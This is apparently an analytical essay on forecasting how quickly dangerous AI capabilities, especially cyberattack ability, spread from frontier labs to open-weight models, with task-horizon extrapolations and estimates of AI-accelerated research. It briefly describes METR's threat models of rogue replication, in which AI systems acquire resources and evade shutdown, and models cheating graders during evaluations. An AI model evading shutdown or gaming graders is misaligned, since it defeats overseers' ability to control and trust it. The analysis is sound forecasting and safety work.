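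In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. A company that concentrates on code in training will probably get a model that is better at hacking than at most other things. Even "cyber" is too broad a category, because in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on short tasks that test one skill at a time than on simulated attacks with dozens of steps. AISI treats the comparison on simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

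By contrast, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released a month later, was about three months behind on Raschka's general index but much further behind in writing attacks. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while The Decoder gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The most serious result on that benchmark is an attack that can run any code on the target. The leading models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

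A lag can also be short because the leader hasn't recently made a big advance in that field. AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. But the closed models they matched came out before the large jump in cyber ability in April 2026. AISI warns that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

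Later results suggest that the cyber lag has not shrunk further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared Zhipu AI's newer GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier in October, using a version of the ECI made up of cyber tests. Barry and AISI used different tests, so we can't tell whether the lag grew after July.

An earlier study by Lyptus Research measured cyber ability by task horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, and that the horizon had been doubling over the same interval since 2024. The best open model could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one could, or about an hour and a half when the closed model could manage three hours.

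None of these estimates covers biological weapons. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 92.9%, but scores this close to the maximum can't distinguish the two models. CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, but measured only how often it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The lag in biology could be shorter or longer than the lag in cyber, so neither is a reliable substitute for the other.

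### What carries followers forward

Followers learn from the leader even if it publishes nothing, because its product shows them what is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes DeepSeek-R1, which came out four months later, as the first really capable open reasoning model, though it did not catch up. When a developer does publish its methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, followers can also avoid repeating the experiments that failed.

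In distillation, the follower sends a very large number of questions to the leader's model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The leader's answers replace examples that the follower would otherwise have to buy from experts or find by trial and error. They are most useful when they include the model's reasoning, because the follower's model can then learn the steps as well as the result.

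Distillation can copy only the abilities that appear in the leading model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this limit may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in writing attacks. Leading American models refuse many requests to write them, so a follower that depends on those models' answers would have few examples to learn from. If so, refusals slow the spread of a dangerous capability as well as preventing misuse by customers. This explanation remains a guess, because the two institutes didn't examine how Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3.

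Developers have begun to defend their models against distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and that companies now hide their models' reasoning. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress. Their lag should grow over the next few releases if they're wrong, and change little because of these defences if they're right. The 64-day lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence that they're right, but it is only one release, and Moonshot AI could have collected its training data before the defences were in place.

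Projects that are behind also need chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. It argues that China could not keep up without American help. Chinese companies have been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US government has recently tightened its rules on this. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI has postponed releases because it can get fewer chips. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Huawei chips.

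Once a developer releases a model's weights, other projects can start from them and skip pretraining, the most expensive stage for many models. People who could never train a model can also run the released one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. Such small models increase the number of users much more than the number of projects.

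Theft can reduce a project's lag to zero in a day. In 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing them with selected researchers. A thief who copies a leader's weights gets the model's current capability, but not the staff, data and hardware needed to build the next one. Trends in past lags can't predict theft, so any estimate of when a second project will have a capability assumes that nobody steals the weights first.

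### How fast training gets cheaper

A follower can eventually train a model as good as today's best, even without copying anyone, because training becomes more efficient. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) analyses this process. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching any given level of performance, so more projects can afford that level (the access effect), and each project can train a model that performs better with the money it has (the performance effect).

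Suppose that today's best model takes 100 units of compute to train, and that better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth. A project with 10 units can now train an equally good model. But the leader can use its 100 units to train a model that would have taken 1,000 before, so it stays ahead even though the old capability has spread.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the projects with the most compute will usually be the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. They want those projects to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before the capabilities spread. The lag between the leading projects and the others is the time available to prepare. The protection is temporary, because each year more projects can afford to reach a fixed danger threshold, however far ahead the leader is by then.

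The time this takes depends on the yearly efficiency gain, g, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a given level falls each year. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute matches today's frontier once efficiency has improved tenfold. That happens after t years, where gᵗ = 10, so

t = ln 10 / ln g

The result depends heavily on g, whose value researchers disagree about. The last column of the table also assumes that the follower's own compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Kumar and Manning expected for AI as a whole.

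| Yearly efficiency gain | Who defends it | Years to match today's frontier, compute fixed | Years if compute also grows 4.1-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 6x | Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 16x | Scher (2025), low estimate | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 60x | Scher (2025), high estimate | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Ho, Denain and colleagues derived their figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI.

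Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the gains from post-training. He looked at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. That is the right comparison for projects that are behind, which need only to match existing capabilities with less compute. His estimate also includes any gains from distillation, so it doesn't measure better algorithms alone.

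Epoch AI's compute estimates imply very different yearly gains in training efficiency depending on which models one compares. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 126 in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a sixth as much and scored 133 in December 2024. That implies a gain of at least 2.8x a year, and more if one allows for the higher score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 both scored 142, but DeepSeek's model came out three months later and took about an eighth of the compute. That implies a gain of several thousand times a year, which is implausible. Anthropic had probably used more compute than it needed to reach that score, and DeepSeek could learn from existing models.

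The Chinese case also tests the formula. If Chinese projects had a sixteenth of the compute of their American rivals and efficiency improved 60x a year, they would match today's frontier after ln 16 / ln 60 ≈ 0.68 years, or eight months. At 3x a year, it would take two and a half years. The measured lag is about six and a half months, which is shorter than efficiency gains alone would produce even at the highest rate. Distillation and growth in China's own compute could account for the difference. The ratio of 16 may also be misleading, because it compares whole countries, and American companies use much of their compute to serve customers.

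For a project that has a tenth of the leader's compute and can't distil the leader's models, a lag of one to two years is a reasonable estimate. For a project that can distil them and keeps buying chips, the measured lags of several months are a better guide than the formula.

### How long a capability stayed with a few

The table uses dated results to show how long two capabilities take to spread. The first is general ability at the level of GPT-5, an ECI of 150. The second is the ability to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

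| | ECI of 150 | Finishing The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| First project | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 (GPT-5) | Anthropic, April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Second project | Google, 18 November 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro) | OpenAI, 23 April 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
| Third project | Anthropic, 5 February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | Moonshot AI, 16 July 2026 (Kimi K3) |
| First open-weight model | Moonshot AI, 20 April 2026 (Kimi K2.6) | Moonshot AI, July 2026 (Kimi K3) |

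OpenAI was alone at the GPT-5 level for a little over three months. After eight and a half months, at least six projects had reached it, including Meta and Alibaba, and anyone could download a model at that level. The date Anthropic reached it is debatable, because Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 149.9 in November. Other projects may also have reached it earlier, since Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results.

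The ability to complete the network attack spread faster. UK AISI and CAISI reported on 23 July that Kimi K3 had finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights by 27 July. The ability had gone from one company to an open-weight model in less than four months. Anthropic must have had Mythos Preview for some time before anyone outside tested it, so the true interval is somewhat longer. Moonshot AI may not have been the third company to do this, because the institutes counted four unnamed closed models that had finished before Kimi K3, and one could have come from a company other than Anthropic or OpenAI.

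Kimi K3 was also much less reliable. The best closed models finished six or seven times out of ten, while Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average. But a person who has downloaded the weights can repeat the attack as often as they can afford to, until a run succeeds.

Capabilities spread much more slowly a few years ago. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, to match GPT-4. A government that based its plans on that case would have expected an open-weight model to finish The Last Ones in mid-2027.

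The leading companies kept their lead in writing browser attacks for longer. In July, Kimi K3 could not turn any of the flaws in ExploitBench into an attack that ran arbitrary code. By 29 October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. The two tests differed and used different browsers, so the results don't prove that GLM-5.3 would succeed where Kimi K3 failed. But they do show that an open-weight model could attack a widely used browser less than two months after OpenAI declared that Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

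## Extrapolating a capability trend to a danger line

Analysts can estimate when AI will reach a danger threshold by extending a trend in measured capability until it meets the threshold. This is only necessary for thresholds that no project has reached, and OpenAI has already declared that it crossed its highest threshold for cyberattacks. Many analysts use the task horizon because it has grown at a fairly regular rate since 2019 and its unit, hours of skilled human work, is easier to connect with a real threat than points on the ECI.

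### The formula

Suppose that the leading project's task horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D days. After t days it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

To find when it reaches a dangerous horizon H*, set H(t) equal to H*, divide both sides by H₀ and take the logarithm to base 2. The result is the time to danger, T:

T = D × log₂(H* / H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left before the threshold. When the threshold is far off, an error in the doubling time changes T more than an error of the same proportion in either horizon. If D is twice as long as the analyst thought, T doubles, but if H* is twice as long, T grows by only one doubling time, however distant the threshold is.

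METR estimates D from a graph of models' task horizons against their release dates. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) drew the first version in the paper that introduced the measure. They needed tasks easy enough for 2019 models and hard enough for 2025 models, so they combined three sets. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest set as 66 small steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest as AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

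To find the trend, METR keeps only the models that beat every earlier model when they came out. It takes the logarithm of each model's horizon and fits a straight line against release date. If the line shows the horizon doubling every 122 days, D is 122. A straight line through the logarithms means the horizon grows exponentially. METR found that exponential growth fit the data up to March 2025 much better than growth by a constant number of minutes a year.

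The extrapolation depends on where the trend line starts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Task length doubled 7.5 times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, it doubled 4.2 times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months. A longer series is less sensitive to a single odd result, but it includes years in which companies trained their models differently.

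### From sixteen hours to a month of work

In March 2026 METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can do one working month of skilled labour, about 167 hours. The number of doublings to go is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

The table multiplies this by three doubling times and counts from the middle of March 2026.

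| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to danger | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 301 days | January 2027 |
| 122 days | Four months, a rate METR first reported in 2025 for recent models | 413 days | May 2027 |
| 196 days | All models since 2019 | 663 days | January 2028 |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's January revision of the measure, gives both the shortest and the longest doubling times. The two figures describe the same models and differ only in how far back the trend line goes, but the projected dates for reaching the danger line are a year apart.

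The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 122 days, the model's successors would reach 167 hours in September 2026 if its true figure is 55 hours, and in August 2027 if it is 8.5 hours. Measurement error for this one model therefore moves the date by eleven months, even if everyone agrees on the trend and the threshold.

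All these dates are for Anthropic. On the middle estimate, a project that is eight months behind Anthropic and improving at the same rate would cross the same line in January 2028.

### Which task horizon counts as dangerous

No experiment shows that 167 hours is the right threshold, and the choice of threshold affects the estimated date more than the choice of doubling time does. A project that starts at 16 hours and doubles every 122 days reaches one working week (40 hours) in August 2026, one working month (167 hours) in May 2027 and one working year (2,000 hours) in July 2028. Choosing a working year instead of a working week therefore moves the date by almost two years.

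The ability to do long tasks isn't itself a threat, so an analyst needs an argument that links a threat to a number of hours. For hacking, there is now some evidence of what that number is. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at its Critical cyber level, can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. If that is roughly right, the danger line for cyberattacks was no higher than about 40 hours. An analyst who had set the line at 167 hours would have forecast May 2027 for the Critical level, which OpenAI declared in September 2026.

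Automated AI research may need a much longer time horizon, because a research project lasts months and early mistakes can ruin later work. A time horizon in hours hardly makes sense for biological weapons, because the feared case is a model that advises a novice, while METR's tasks measure how well a model writes and runs software by itself.

The threshold also needs a success rate. In the formula for the task horizon, when β is 1, the longest task that a model completes with probability p is

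t = h × (1 − p) / p

where h is the 50% horizon. For a model with h at 16 hours, someone who needs it to succeed 95% of the time can rely on it for tasks of about 50 minutes. Someone content with one success in twenty attempts can give it tasks of 304 hours. METR's tasks don't go that far, so the 304 is only what the curve implies. But the two cases correspond to real threats. A hacker can usually try again after a failure, while a company that wants AI to do its research with hardly any supervision needs it to be reliable.

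### METR's case that danger was still some way off

METR has used extrapolation to argue that a developer's next models would be safe. It did this in August 2025 for the successors of GPT-5, and in November for those of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model specialised in programming. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 42 minutes. METR assessed future models because the risks it had in mind can arise while a developer is using a model internally.

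The report considers two threats that could lead to AI taking control from people. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems acquire money and computers, run themselves on those computers and evade attempts to shut them down. METR didn't assess biological weapons or misuse.

To get an upper limit for the next six months, METR recalculated the horizons of OpenAI's models many times on randomly resampled data. Each recalculation gave a possible growth rate and a possible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR used these to draw a trend line. It started each line 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI was already using something equally capable by then. The upper limit for each future date was the value that only 2.5% of the lines exceeded. For April 2026 this was 13 hours 25 minutes,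 and METR thought that most reasonable variants of the method would give less than 20 hours.

It then argued that 20 hours was not enough for either threat. Suppose that checking and correcting a model's code takes a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Even if the model writes the code instantly, the person can work at most

1 / 0.1 = 10 times as fast

so a greater speed-up would require models that hardly anyone has to check. An agent with a 20-hour horizon at 50% success would have an 80% horizon of only about five hours, and would still fail at more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR had also seen agents do worse in practice than on its tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they tried to stock a vending machine. Rogue replication would be harder still, since the agents would have to do without mistakes while police and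 fraud investigators looked for them.

OpenAI's later models provide a partial check on the upper limit. According to Lee, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached about six hours, and AIgazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis* gives 6.5 hours for that model, which was released in February. Both are well under the limit. METR's August list of horizons had no figure for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, so its horizon may have been close to 16 hours, which would be above the limit.

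Anthropic's Mythos Preview exceeded METR's forecast, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more within about four months of METR's report. METR had made the forecast for OpenAI alone, and it did not hold as a limit for the whole industry.

METR's conclusion has held up better than its number. Its later study of Anthropic put the speed-up in the company's progress at about 1.9 times in October 2026, which is far below ten, though not quite the same quantity. In spring 2026 METR also judged that agents could not keep a rogue deployment going against a determined effort to stop it. The conclusion held up because METR had left a margin between 20 hours and the horizons that would worry it, and because it had good reasons to think agents were worse at messy work than at its tests.

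The same argument would be much harder to make today. If Astra can do 40-hour tasks and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports, the central forecast for six months after its release is

40 × 2^(6/3.6) ≈ 127 hours

and an upper limit would be higher. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had named horizons that would lower its confidence that catastrophic risk was absent: about 40 hours at 50% success, or 8 hours at 80%. Astra may already have reached the first of these, so METR would need other grounds for calling its successors safe. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warned that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

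Outsiders also had to take part of the argument on trust. OpenAI assured METR that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning and shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit. METR didn't verify these statements. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff reviewed and approved the report.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. By early 2026 it did not have enough of the harder tasks. The January revision had raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated.

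METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, also attributes the uncertainty in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* to the longest tasks, where METR has fewer measured human times and more often has to guess them. Her colleague David Rein told people on Twitter to take the phrase "extremely noisy" literally.

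METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. The 16-hour figure in the example above is therefore at the limit of what those tasks could measure, and the true value could easily have been higher.

The projected date also depends on how cheating is scored. METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes if successful cheating counted as success. The difference is half a doubling, or two months at the middle rate. In June 2026 METR got three figures for the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. With a doubling time of 122 days, 11 hours would put the one-month line in October 2027 and 71 hours would put it in November 2026. At 270 hours, OpenAI would already have crossed it.

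Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for forecasting useful work, because a model that fools the grader hasn't produced a working program. But the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, so the 11-hour estimate is probably too low.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding fifty 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design, if two specialists attempt each one, for a total of 3,200 hours of work. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, a set that adequately measures 16-hour models would need tasks eight times as long a year later.

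METR nevertheless produced a new set. It published the results on 20 November 2026, in a report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set includes much longer tasks than before, and the exponential trend continued. Faisal's figures of one working week for Astra and 3.6 months per doubling describe these results. They give a new estimate for the one-month line:

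3.6 × log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 7.4 months

That is April 2027, counting from Astra's release at the start of September, and only a month earlier than the middle estimate from Mythos Preview. The agreement is encouraging because the new figure is based on different tasks and a different model from a different company. But the two estimates agree only on when a model will reach a 167-hour horizon, not on whether that horizon is dangerous.

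METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, and the models did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing a good evaluation is representative of AI researchers' daily work, so a model could reach a very long horizon on tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to run a research project.

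### Whether progress has sped up

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By September Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. The trend may have become steeper, though one forecaster's surprise is weak evidence of that.

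Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested this on four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's task horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was two separate lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once, at any date. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest of them was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date.

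A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, such as the task horizons up to January 2024, and compared its forecast with the results from the next six months. It then added one data point at a time and repeated the test until it had used all the data. To check whether the best curve had come first by chance, it removed data points in turn and looked for changes in the ranking. It also prepared the data in four different ways and reached the same main conclusions each time.

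Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line from 2023 onwards, and the pair of lines predicted best across those three. Reasoning models jumped ahead of the others when they first appeared in 2024, then improved two to three times as fast. On the task horizon, making the line two or three times as steep cuts the doubling time to a half or a third. This favours using 89 or 122 days in the formula rather than 196, because the 196-day line averages over two periods with different speeds.

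Several of the upward curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and they have different implications for the future. Suppose that the next doubling takes 122 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The 3.4 doublings from 16 to 167 hours then take 365 days instead of 413, so the date moves forward by less than seven weeks. But the total time for all future doublings, however many there are, is

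122 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,220 days

and the curve reaches an infinite horizon in July 2029. Nobody can build a model with an infinite horizon, so such a curve has to fail at some point, and six months of good predictions can't tell us when. For a threshold only three or four doublings away, the choice of curve matters less than the measurement error. For one that is ten doublings away, it can matter more than anything else. AI that speeds up AI research is one reason the trend might really bend upwards.

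WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for such conditions. But it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change with much confidence. The other three measures mostly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check abilities may not have sped up as much.

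Part of the acceleration in task horizons may also come from the way METR measures them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

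Frontier models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, between GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40. A trend line that includes those years may be too steep for what comes after. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection to capability scales in general. It is more serious for extrapolation than for measuring lag, because the formula treats every doubling as an equal step. But the easy stretch can't fully explain the speed-up, because the ECI also sped up and does not use human time. The doublings that matter for a one-month threshold all lie in the region where Fithian found regular behaviour, at least as far as the tasks reach.

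The pace could also fall. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay about the January figures, estimates progress at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. A company could increase the compute it used for reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute while that share was small, but once the share is large, the two can only grow at the same rate. METR's results up to November 2026 did not show the slowdown, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold a year.

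### Benchmarks and the work inside AI companies

The most serious challenge to these extrapolations is that horizons on METR's tasks may have little to do with real work. In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. He calculated that, at a success rate of 80%, the models handled tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools.

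To find the task horizons that benchmarks would predict, Naam used a rule of thumb that a five-point rise in the ECI corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the 80% horizon would be roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the one he found there, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times as long. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

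*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers, because the people timed on the tasks were a small and unrepresentative group, and the tasks rarely involve scarce resources, other people or mistakes with serious consequences.

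METR accepts much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap would not by itself contradict its results.

Some of the gap arises because the estimates are based on different people's time. METR measures how long a task takes a capable newcomer, while OpenAI's and Google's tasks belong to people who already know the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the expert is ten times as fast, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of three to four. That is about two doublings, or eight months of progress at 122 days per doubling.

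Whether the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is growing matters more than its size. If real-work horizons are always shorter by a factor of k, AI reaches the danger line D × log₂(k) later than forecast, where D is the doubling time. A factor of 33 would mean a delay of about 20 months. If real-work horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay gets longer every year.

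OpenAI's November figures allow a rough test. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table is based on fitting METR's curve through the two points for each month, with task lengths set at the geometric midpoints of the ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

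| Horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October figure at 80% agrees with Naam's, but this may be partly luck, since the figure lies well below the shortest task in the calculation and he used fuller data. The doubling times could be fairly inaccurate, because there are only two points for each month. But the table suggests how the same company's data can support both sides. Agents have become much better at long tasks but are almost as unreliable as before on short ones. At 50% success, progress on real work is only a little slower than on METR's tasks, but at 80% it has nearly stalled, as Naam maintains.

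If extended, the 50% trend reaches the line of one working month in May 2029, and the 80% trend reaches it around 2041. Seven months of data can't support an extrapolation over fourteen years, so neither date is a serious forecast. But the gap between them shows how much the date depends on the reliability a threat requires. Fully automated research needs reliable agents, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to distrust the 2027 dates for it.

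This reason is much weaker for cyberattacks. Astra was already in use in September, when OpenAI's researchers could rely on its agents for only about 15 minutes of work. Yet by then Astra had built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. The attacks had a clear test of success, which makes hacking more like METR's tasks than like most research.

A few measurements would settle much of the disagreement about research. OpenAI could ask both a newcomer and an insider to complete the same sample of internal tasks, which would show how much of the 33-fold gap is due to familiarity. It could also test each new model on a fixed set of those tasks. Researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a success rate based on whatever they assigned that month may hide progress. If companies published results at both 50% and 80%, outsiders could see whether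 reliability eventually catches up. Google has published figures for only one period. Anthropic, whose model is the starting point of the example above, has released much less detail than OpenAI, so outsiders can't make the comparison for it.

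## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

A forecast with a fixed doubling time assumes that AI research will continue at its present speed. Research may speed up, because AI companies use their own models to do it, and each better model is more useful for building the next one. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks that today's models can't do this but may be able to in the near future.

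This feedback loop can still be weak. Staff may work much faster without the company making much faster progress, and each new model may be harder to improve than the last.

### Why a company speeds up less than its staff

Suppose a company takes 100 days to improve a model, of which staff spend 40 writing code and 60 waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. AI that makes coding ten times as fast cuts the 40 days to 4, so the improvement takes 64 days and the company is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the company would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

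People change what they do when code takes less time to write. Anthropic's staff once needed a day or two to turn an idea into working code, so they left some experiments undone. With AI's help they now test far more ideas, one of them told METR, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). But the extra experiments need chips, and many of them will find nothing useful.

Thomas Kwa of METR looks for such limits in the amount of code a company produces. Suppose coding used to take half of staff time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because the other work would still take as long as before. If a company's code output rises much more than that, either the limit is less strict or staff are writing code they wouldn't have thought worth the effort before. This is Kwa's own opinion, and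 others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must work for a company's overall progress to double. She treats capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the company's methods. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the progress, and that compute keeps growing at its old rate. The methods then have to improve three times as fast:

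0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Cotra also assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. If computing power stays fixed, the rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Her range is about four to nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

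The same formula shows what happens if AI makes every researcher twelve times as fast. Methods improve √12 ≈ 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.5 ≈ 2.2

times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A huge gain for individuals can therefore be a modest one for the company. The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If the rate of discovery rises with labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling it takes about 5 times as much labour. If the power is 0.3, it takes 39 times as much.

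### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

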